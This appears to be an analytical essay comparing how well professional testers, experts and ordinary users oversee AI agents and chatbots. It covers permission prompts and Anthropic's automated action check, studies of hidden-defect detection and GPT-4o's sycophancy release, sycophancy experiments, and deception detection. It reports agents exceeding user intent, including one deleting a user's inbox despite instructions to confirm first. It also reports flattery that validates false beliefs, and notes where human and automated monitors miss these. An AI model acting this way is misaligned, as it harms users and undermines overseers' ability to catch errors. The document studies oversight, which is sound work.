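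The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, an automated check in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped a command, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
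| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both safeguards would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder for people to catch, so people are a weak backup for it.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's catch rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue could explain the fall, and the rare-target effect could explain why testers' rate was low throughout. But testers who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so some of the fall may come from differences between testers unless the researchers randomized when each dangerous command appeared.

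These testers were trained evaluators doing a user's job. Their experience in testing did not make them good at noticing danger when they had other work to do and nobody had told them to look for it. However, the study included neither security experts nor ordinary users, so it can't show how either group would compare with these testers.

The testers were also not working on their own code. People might check more carefully when their own files are at stake, and they would know better which commands were normal. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than people who have used an agent for months. The results are enough to estimate the average catch rate to within about two percentage points, but because each tester saw only one dangerous command, they don't show whether one tester in seven is reliably alert or every tester catches about one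 command in seven.

Anthropic published the experiment in an announcement promoting the automated check. Clearly dangerous commands may suit such a check better than doubtful ones. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Careful users have an advantage here because they know what they agreed to, but the experiment did not test this. Anthropic says the check should not replace careful human review where mistakes would be serious.

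### Why an approval rate is not a catch rate

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The figure alone is weak evidence of that. Suppose two prompts in 1,000 are dangerous and users refuse 30. The approval rate would be 97% whether users caught both dangerous commands, one or neither.

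Anthropic's earlier post put the approval rate at 93%. The higher figure could mean that users have become less careful or that the agent now proposes fewer bad commands.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. This shows that they don't approve everything automatically, but it isn't a catch rate either, because a person can reject a safe plan when they want something else. Users can judge a plan by comparing what the agent intends to do with what they want, but to judge a command they have to work out what it will do to the computer.

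Anthropic did not report how often the testers in the experiment refused harmless commands. In the field, users refuse about 3% of prompts of any kind. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their discernment (d′) would be about 0.8 and their reluctance to object (c) about 1.5. That value of c implies a very high threshold for objecting, but the results would look the same if most testers had not read the command.

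Many users see few prompts or none. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. If people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in sessions with prompts and none in sessions without them, they would catch about 10% overall. In August 2026, Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Users of those plans now see prompts mostly after the check has blocked something. These prompts are more likely to matter, so people may read them more carefully, but the experiment did not test this.

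Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The difference does not prove that the check prevented harm, because users chose their approval method and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners' decisions about whether to approve an agent's action depended on how risky the action was, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. The researchers warn that tools should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may only reflect fatigue.

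### When lay people approve actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people with no professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, shopping and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on an automated review, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

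The people who set rules did worst. The share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than for people who were asked to approve each action, and 14.5 points lower than for the automated review. Most of their rules (114 of 140) were "ask", so they still had to make those decisions during the day. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, users had personally approved 133.

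Those figures also give a rough catch rate for each group. At four rules per person, 140 rules correspond to 35 people, who faced 245 unwanted actions in total. They blocked 97, or about 40%. This implies catch rates of about 60% for the people who approved each action and about 54% for the automated review.

Lay people caught about 60% of unwanted actions in Yan's study, while professional testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's. This doesn't mean that lay people are better at oversight. In Yan's study, more than a third of the actions were unwanted, supervising the agent was the participants' only task, and the prompts described each action instead of just showing a technical command. But because the conditions of a test can matter more than who takes part, the testers' 13.6% can't be treated as an upper limit for ordinary users.

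### Experienced users stop approving and start interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more of the agent's turns, which last from when it starts working until it stops. They interrupt about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

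Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Approvals alone would make it look as if these users had given up on oversight. But the technology news site The Decoder reports the same data under a heading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

Neither an interruption nor a refusal proves that the user caught an error. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they had what they needed. An agent that runs without approval may also work longer in each turn, which gives users more time to interrupt it.

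These are correlations, so experience may not be the cause. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may give it harder tasks. Claude Code's default settings also pushed new users towards approving each action. Anthropic adds that programming is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test code before they release it.

Stepping in after an agent has acted works only if the damage can be undone. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public platform are irreversible.

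### Does knowing the subject help?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. An AI model read each session and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a program had to follow.

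Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that the user achieved what they set out to do and that there was firm evidence of it, such as code that passed its tests. The differences were also large when something went wrong, for instance when a test failed or the user complained:

| How troubled sessions ended | Novices | More expert users |
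|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 4% | 15% for experts |
| At least partial success | 60% | 80–81% for intermediate users and above |
| Abandoned | 19% | 5–7% for everyone else |

"Abandoned" here means the session failed and produced no code. Giving up is not always bad oversight, since a novice who stops using a failing agent has at least not accepted its work. People who accept bad work without noticing its flaws are more worrying, and these figures don't count them.

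The analysis compared sessions with similar kinds of work, value, subject and date, from people in similar occupations, but experts may still have chosen tasks that suited the agent better. The expertise rating also depended partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so catching errors was partly built into the definition of expertise. The model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. In a later post on sharing its data with outside researchers, Anthropic warns that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

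*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, so the problem was obvious, and in the remaining two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

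Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups were small, so their figures represent only about two defects out of 12 and eight out of 14. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that testers recruited for their familiarity with agents may not catch more errors.

Participants did more than run the automatic checks in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect, but they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would show this, because the balance should then be zero, but running the supplied example again might not. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect but did not understand what it meant.

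In 79% of the tasks where participants missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking users whether they checked well enough would therefore be a poor substitute for planting errors.

People seemed more alert after an obvious failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, it is another reason to expect people to check less carefully when errors are rare.

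### Watching the agent and reviewing its work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who had some familiarity with agents. In the first study, participants used an agent that works in a web browser. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one. Half of those participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

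The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, and state of residence affects the price. Only two participants noticed. No specialist could have judged this assumption without knowing where the family lived, but any user could have corrected it at once if they had seen it.

In the third study, participants judged whether an agent's finished answers were right. For half of the tasks they saw the usual record of its steps, and for the other half a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The new display helped them find errors faster but raised accuracy only from 73% to 77%. Going by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display (4.8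 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6).

People may also avoid harm without noticing the danger. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied web pages designed to manipulate visitors, for example with settings that share their data unless they object. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on eight others by watching a recording of it at work. They could let the recording play, pause it or skip the task.

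People avoided ten of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often with the agent than alone, four equally often and two less often. They avoided harmful default settings 80% of the time with the agent and 33% alone. Yet they reported noticing manipulation in only 34% of tasks with the agent, compared with 41% alone. Many looked only at what the agent had chosen. "I did not even see other ones," said one participant about the products the agent had passed over.

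Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution, because people often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. The agent itself may also have contributed, since it had been the most resistant to manipulation in an earlier round of tests. These users would look like better overseers if judged by harm avoided than if judged by what they noticed.

Experienced developers also limit how much of an agent's work they look at. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them, 12 from the same technology company. The developers set limits on the agent before it started, planned the work with it and reviewed the results afterwards. They rarely watched it while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

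When they reviewed the results, many relied on shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the code for anything odd. Anyone who relied on passed tests would have missed the hidden defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Trusting the plan has a similar weakness, as people who accepted wrong answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable.

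The developers also tended to trust the agent in areas they did not know well. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". A senior developer in this position is closer to an ordinary user than to a domain expert. Agents make this position more common because they let people produce work they could not have done themselves.

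### A difference in degree or in kind?

Field data suggest that experienced and new users oversee agents in different ways. New users mostly approve actions one at a time, while experienced users more often let the agent run and step in later. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did much of their oversight before the agent started or after it finished. A developer therefore may not be able to measure experts' catch rate and simply estimate how much lower ordinary users' would be. The hidden-defect experiment is more consistent with that approach, since everyone had the same task and better programmers did better at it.

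An invented example shows how this could mislead a test. Suppose an agent takes 100 harmful actions, 80 of them reversible. A novice answers every prompt and catches 14% of the actions, then reviews the results and catches 17% of the remaining reversible ones. An expert turns off the prompts and catches 57% of the reversible actions in review. These rates are close to those of the professional testers, the beginners and the advanced programmers above.

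| Invented example | Caught at the prompt | Reversible harm stopped or undone (of 80) | Irreversible harm stopped (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who answers prompts | 14% | 23 | 3 |
| Expert who reviews afterwards | 0% | 46 | 0 |

The expert prevents or repairs almost twice as much harm overall as the novice, but would rank below the novice on a test that counted only refused prompts. Counting only errors found in review would favour the expert, but it would leave out the irreversible actions, none of which the expert stopped. If both people had to answer every prompt, their catch rates could be compared, but the expert's rate would measure a kind of oversight that the expert doesn't normally use.

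## Sycophancy: who notices it and who likes it

People who notice a wrong dose or a deleted file usually have a reason to object, but sycophancy pleases the person who should catch it. If the parent with the paracetamol suspects that a high fever calls for a double dose, a sycophantic chatbot will agree. The parent then comes away more confident in a dangerous idea and happier with the chatbot.

People often catch an error because it conflicts with something they believe. A sycophantic answer removes the conflict, which lowers discernment (d′). It also gives people less reason to complain, which raises their reluctance to object (c). It can even lead users to rate worse answers higher, which is the most harmful effect for the company.

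### Testers and users disagreed about GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model for many ChatGPT users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

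Before release, the model did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, none of which tracked sycophancy. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to it, which staff call a "vibe check". Some worried about its changed tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, these checks did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for a while.

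OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. The test group's ratings and usage suggested that they liked it, and OpenAI gave this more weight than its testers' unease.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

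The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* relays a harsher account from the *New York Times*, in which the team responsible for the model's tone called the update too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, while users in the A/B test came back more often. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, the warning came from testers and users responded favorably to the update.

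The testers were trained evaluators who were there to judge the model's behaviour. They knew OpenAI's written rules for its models, which discourage sycophancy, and they presumably weren't asking for advice about their own lives. A user who wants comfort after an argument is in a much worse position to notice that the model is giving it too readily.

Still, one case doesn't show that vibe checks are reliable. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had said that every one of them felt slightly off, their warning about this one would have meant little. OpenAI does not report how often its testers raised similar concerns about updates that turned out fine, so their false alarm rate is unknown.

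Users were not unanimous either. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* reported complaints within days of the update, including from Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI. Other users had been delighted with ChatGPT even before the update. In March, OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with it. A company that looks for problems only among complaints would have missed these emails, which *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes as one of the first signs of trouble.

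In its first post about the case, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let interested users try a model early and comment on it directly.

### What one flattering conversation does

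Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They studied *social sycophancy*, in which an AI affirms the user's actions or self-image, not just a factual claim. The 11 models they tested, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The models affirmed the user in 51% of the cases where the forum had decided the user was in the wrong.

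The affirmation was often hard to recognise. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this unconventional, but said it seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. It never told the user they were right, and the answer reads like a neutral analysis.

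Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The table compares people who got the sycophantic version with those who got the non-sycophantic version.

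| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic version. They rated its answers about 9% to 15% higher for quality. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. A company that ran these experiments as an A/B test and looked only at the ratings would have released the version that made people less willing to apologise.

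The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. In the live chats, nobody else had judged who was right, so some people may have had good reason not to apologise. The imagined conflicts partly avoid this problem, though their standard for who was right is the opinion of Reddit users.

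Stanford reports that participants rated the flattering and critical AIs as objective equally often, and infers that they could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. But equal averages are only weak evidence that nobody noticed the flattery. Some participants may have called the critical AI biased because they disliked being criticised, while others recognised the flattery and called that AI biased, and the two reactions could cancel out.

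Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, thinks users know that chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic. Consistent with this, when Cheng and colleagues labelled the same replies as coming from an AI or a person, participants trusted the replies labelled as AI less, but the approval in them was just as influential.

### Ratings barely track how sycophantic a model is

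Cheng and colleagues compared two extremes, whereas Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, one had no special instructions, and the other two were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed the model towards a wrong answer. In another, the model judged the same conflict as told by each side. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it on five-point scales.

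| Version | Accuracy after pushback | Told both sides they were not at fault | Respect, compared with accuracy-first version | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | 19% | | |
| No special instructions | 60% | 25% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly agreeable | 45% | 41% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly agreeable | 9% | 63% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Users gave the most accurate version the lowest ratings and did not clearly distinguish between the other three. A developer who relied on these ratings would have rejected the best version and would have had no reason to prefer the one that kept 60% of its answers right over the one that kept 9%. If users' ratings count as their oversight, the ranking claim fails badly here.

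The ratings came from discussions of opinion, though, where the chatbot had few factual answers to get wrong, and the raters never saw it abandon a correct answer under pressure. Naveed and Fain also couldn't separate the effect of disagreement from that of a colder tone, so an equally accurate but warmer version might have been rated higher. In a second experiment, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's feedback, and their final drafts were about equally good with all four versions, so users' lower opinion of the accurate version did them little harm in this study.

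These results also help explain those of Cheng and colleagues. The version with no special instructions was already quite sycophantic, and adding more flattery did not make people like it more. People may punish criticism more than they reward extra praise. If so, ordinary users' ratings would be an especially poor way for a company to find out that its model is already too agreeable.

People may also want something other than good advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim et al., 2026), participants chose between styles of AI response. Most preferred the sycophantic style because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. A user who gives a thumbs-up may be honestly reporting that feeling, so it is a mistake to treat the rating as a judgement of the advice.

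### Students who did worse without noticing

It is easier to tell whether sycophancy does harm when the task has a right answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 novice students who knew the basic concepts tried to repair two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. Each student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective chatbot for the other. Both chatbots received the same information about the student's misconceptions, but the sycophantic one was told to go along with them.

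Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, and the 5% was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They brought a similar number of misconceptions to each chatbot and relied on both about equally. The difference was that the corrective chatbot told them when they were on the wrong track, while the sycophantic one helped them continue.

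Students nevertheless gave both chatbots similar ratings for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. They rated the corrective chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, and when using it they felt more engaged and thought their program had improved more. These differences were some sign of the problem, but a company that asked only whether the chatbot was helpful would have missed them. The study had 24 participants, so it could have missed small differences in the other ratings.

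In interviews afterwards, Bo and colleagues asked whether the students had noticed any difference between the chatbots:

| What students noticed | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A difference related to sycophancy, such as more agreement | 7 | 29% |
| Some other difference, such as tone or formatting | 5 | 21% |
| No difference | 12 | 50% |

The paper also states that 71% of students detected no differences. In fact, half noticed no difference at all, and 71% (17 of 24, the sum of the last two rows) is the share who missed the sycophancy.

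Some students noticed that one chatbot had been less useful but blamed themselves. One thought their questions had been uninformed, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any. Users who reason like this notice a symptom of the fault but won't report it as a problem with the chatbot.

Students who knew about sycophancy in general did not necessarily notice it in the experiment. When interviewers brought it up, 12 of the 24 students described everyday chatbots contradicting themselves to agree. But neither how often students used chatbots nor how well they knew the subject matter predicted whether they noticed the sycophancy in the experiment. All the students were beginners, so the study provides little evidence about what specialists would notice.

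### Has anyone compared testers with users?

No published study appears to have had trained evaluators and ordinary users judge the same sycophantic answers under the same conditions. The closest evidence is a check that Bo and colleagues made before their experiment. They asked a machine-learning expert from outside the team to compare a sycophantic chatbot's replies to a small set of questions with a corrective chatbot's, without saying which chatbot had written which. When a question contained a misconception, the expert found the sycophantic reply more validating 77% of the time and the corrective reply more validating 3%. The expert also judged the corrective chatbot more accurate in 83% of comparisons.

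The difference between the expert's 77% and the students' 29% can't simply be attributed to expertise, because they worked under different conditions. The expert saw the replies side by side and had instructions to judge how validating they were. The students used one chatbot at a time while trying to repair a program, and nobody had told them what to look for. They might have done nearly as well as the expert if they had seen the same pairs of replies.

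Other studies show that people can label sycophancy fairly consistently when they are looking for it. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators applied written criteria to 48 conversations, and any two of them agreed on the overall label 86% of the time. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), three expert annotators read 140 users' posts, each with a model's response, and agreed substantially on how far the model supported the user's opinions or actions. But annotators can agree and still be wrong, and two of the three in the 48-conversation study had co-written the paper, so they already understood its criteria.

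None of these experts was the person being flattered, which may matter more than their training. A trained evaluator who asks a chatbot about their own quarrel could be as easy to please as anyone else, and an ordinary user who reads a stranger's conversation might spot the flattery immediately. Reddit users judged other people to be in the wrong in cases where AI models took those people's side.

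### How users notice sycophancy

Some users notice sycophancy in their own conversations. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied discussions of sycophancy on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. The researchers picked these out of 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, which they found by searching for posts from the second half of 2025 with words such as "flattery".

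The easiest sign to spot was stock praise, such as calling every question excellent. Other users ran small tests, much like those a professional tester might run. One proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it supported them all. Some pretended to be someone else, compared the answers with another chatbot's, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed its position when they worded the question differently.

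We can't estimate from the posts how many users notice sycophancy, because people who never noticed it had nothing to post about. The posts also probably overrepresent obvious flattery, since the neutral-sounding approval that Cheng and colleagues describe would give a reader much less to complain about.

Some users who noticed sycophancy didn't want it to stop. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirming answers on purpose. Whether their acceptance of sycophancy counts as a failure of oversight depends on what they need. Affirmation may help somebody get through a bad night, but it could do serious harm if the same person asks whether to stop taking medication.

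### Why knowing about sycophancy is not enough

Companies might simply warn users about sycophancy if users who know about it could always correct for it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can, using simulated users who draw perfectly logical conclusions from what they hear. The user starts undecided between a true and a false view. In each round, the user states an opinion, the chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence and reports one, and the user updates their belief. Each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of favouring the true view.

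An impartial chatbot picks a piece at random, so 40% of what it reports favours the false view. A sycophantic chatbot that never lies can still pick whichever piece supports the user. If the user has just voiced the false view, the chance that at least one of the two pieces supports it is

1 − 0.6² = 64%

If the false view were true, an impartial chatbot would report supporting evidence 60% of the time. A user who keeps voicing the false view therefore hears almost the same thing from a truthful but sycophantic chatbot as they would from an impartial one if they were right. A user who also voiced the opposite view would be more likely to notice the sycophancy, because the chatbot would then support that view too.

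Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the simulated users became at least 99% sure of a false view. When a chatbot that could also invent evidence flattered them in every reply, this happened to half of the users who believed it was impartial. It happened much less often to users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when it flattered them in 10% to 50% of its replies. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious enough for them to discount what the chatbot said.

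When the chatbot could report only true evidence, informed users had more trouble detecting the flattery, and they remained at risk even when it flattered them most of the time. Preventing a chatbot from making things up therefore doesn't prevent it from misleading people, even those who know it tends to flatter.

These users are simulated, so the percentages don't predict how many real people would be misled. The simulated users also have no source of information except the chatbot. A person who knows the subject starts out closer to the truth, and Chandra and colleagues found that this makes them harder to mislead. A pharmacist could reject the double dose even if the chatbot gave several true facts in favour of it. A personal quarrel has no such expert, because the chatbot and anyone who reads the conversation usually know only one side of the story.

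The simulation also suggests that the GPT-4o update may have been an easy case because its flattery was crude. A model that flattered people less often, or with carefully chosen facts, might have stayed in use longer.

### Can a few alert users warn the company?

OpenAI's policy of gradual release depends on someone noticing faults in use. The table shows what would happen if a million people encountered a sycophantic fault, 1% of them recognised it, and 1% of those reported it. It also shows what would happen if 29% recognised it, as in Bo and colleagues' interviews. That rate is probably too optimistic, because the interviewers asked the students directly about differences.

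| Invented example | 1% recognise the fault | 29% recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| People who meet the fault | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Recognise it | 10,000 | 290,000 |
| Report it | 100 | 2,900 |
| Do not recognise it and get no warning | 990,000 | 710,000 |

A company may be able to find the fault from 100 reports. But at the 1% rate, there are 9,900 unwarned people for every report, and adding users does not improve that ratio. If the company needs 100 reports before it acts, a million people will have encountered the fault by then, compared with about 34,500 at the 29% rate.

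A small trial may produce no reports. If 5,000 people try the new version, and one in 10,000 users would recognise and report the fault, the chance of at least one report is about 39%.

The reports can also disappear in an average. Suppose that 50,000 of the million people click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that 80% of them would have approved of the old version. Flattery turns 1,000 thumbs-down into thumbs-up, while the 100 people who report the fault switch from thumbs-up to thumbs-down:

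| Invented example | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40,000 | 10,000 | 80.0% |
| Sycophantic version | 40,900 | 9,100 | 81.8% |

Approval rises by 1.8 points, so the new version appears to be an improvement. The 100 warnings are about 1% of the thumbs-down, and a company that looks only at the total will never see them. Someone has to read the complaints and recognise that these 100 are about something different from the other 9,000.

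Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had a severe potential to distort beliefs, most often because Claude validated what the user already thought. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations are too rare to change the overall rating much, but any effect they have is to raise it.

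The ratings came only from people who chose to give them, and a conversation that could mislead someone doesn't always do so. But Sharma and colleagues also found people who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated, and most of them still held those beliefs. Others had sent personal messages drafted by Claude and immediately regretted sending them. These users could usefully report their regret, but by then they have sent the message and may already have given the draft a thumbs-up.

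OpenAI recognised the fault in GPT-4o within a few days of its release, which supports the argument from scale. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI, and the flattery was blatant. Yet some of those who raised the alarm were unusually well placed to do so. A former head of OpenAI knows far more about AI than most users and can count on the company's attention. The same complaint from an unknown user might have been one of the 9,100 thumbs-down ratings.

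A few testers can in principle notice the faults that a very large number of users would. If 20 testers each have only a 10% chance of independently noticing a fault, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The testers may not be independent, because people who have learned to look for the same problems tend to miss the same ones. In April 2025, though, several testers warned OpenAI about an update before any of its 500 million users could have. OpenAI released it anyway because the average user in the trial seemed to like it.

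## Deception: what testers can see that users cannot

OpenAI's testers noticed GPT-4o's odd tone by chatting with it, which any user could have done. Deception can be impossible to notice just by chatting. An AI's output is deceptive if it leads a person to a false belief and the system produced it, or training favoured it, because it has that effect. Deceptive output may look the same on screen as a sound answer or an ordinary mistake. The evidence is often in material that testers may have and users usually don't: logs, the true answer, the reasoning the system wrote before answering, or its answers to the same question on other occasions.

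If testers catch more deception than users do, they may be better judges (*skill*) or they may simply see more (*access*). Suppose we could test both groups both ways:

| Invented catch rates | Final message only | Message, log and repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 35% | 90% |
| Users | 30% | 75% |

A test before release would measure 90%, but the figure in ordinary use would be 30%. That 60-point gap would shrink by only 5 points if users became as skilled as testers but still saw only the message, and by 45 if users saw what testers see.

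Testers who can ask a chatbot the same question many times can catch some problems without expertise. Suppose a chatbot answers a question falsely one time in five. A user who asks once has nothing to compare the answer with. A tester who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting both true and false answers (1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 0.2¹⁰), and anyone can see from the contradiction that something is wrong. Repetition doesn't help if the chatbot gives the same false answer every time.

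### Spotting human liars

Psychologists have mostly studied how well people detect lies without access to information that ordinary users lack. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of lies and mistook 39% of true statements for lies. The average d′, a measure of how well they distinguished lies from true statements, was 0.24.

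In 20 comparisons, experts such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors did about as well as other people at judging whether the same statements were lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006) likewise found that professionals were right 55.5% of the time and lay people 54.2%.

Researchers disagree about whether professionals detect lies better than other people. *A Few Can Catch a Liar* reports that two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists were highly accurate when they judged videos of people talking about their opinions. Bond and DePaulo think chance best explains occasional high scores, because such scores come from tests with few statements and from only some of the judges.

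People may be so bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few reliable signs to find (*Why do lie-catchers fail?*, 2011). *Active Deception Detection* attributes the problem to the lack of signs that hold across people and situations. It recommends collecting facts to check the story against, and warns that merely asking questions works no better than watching.

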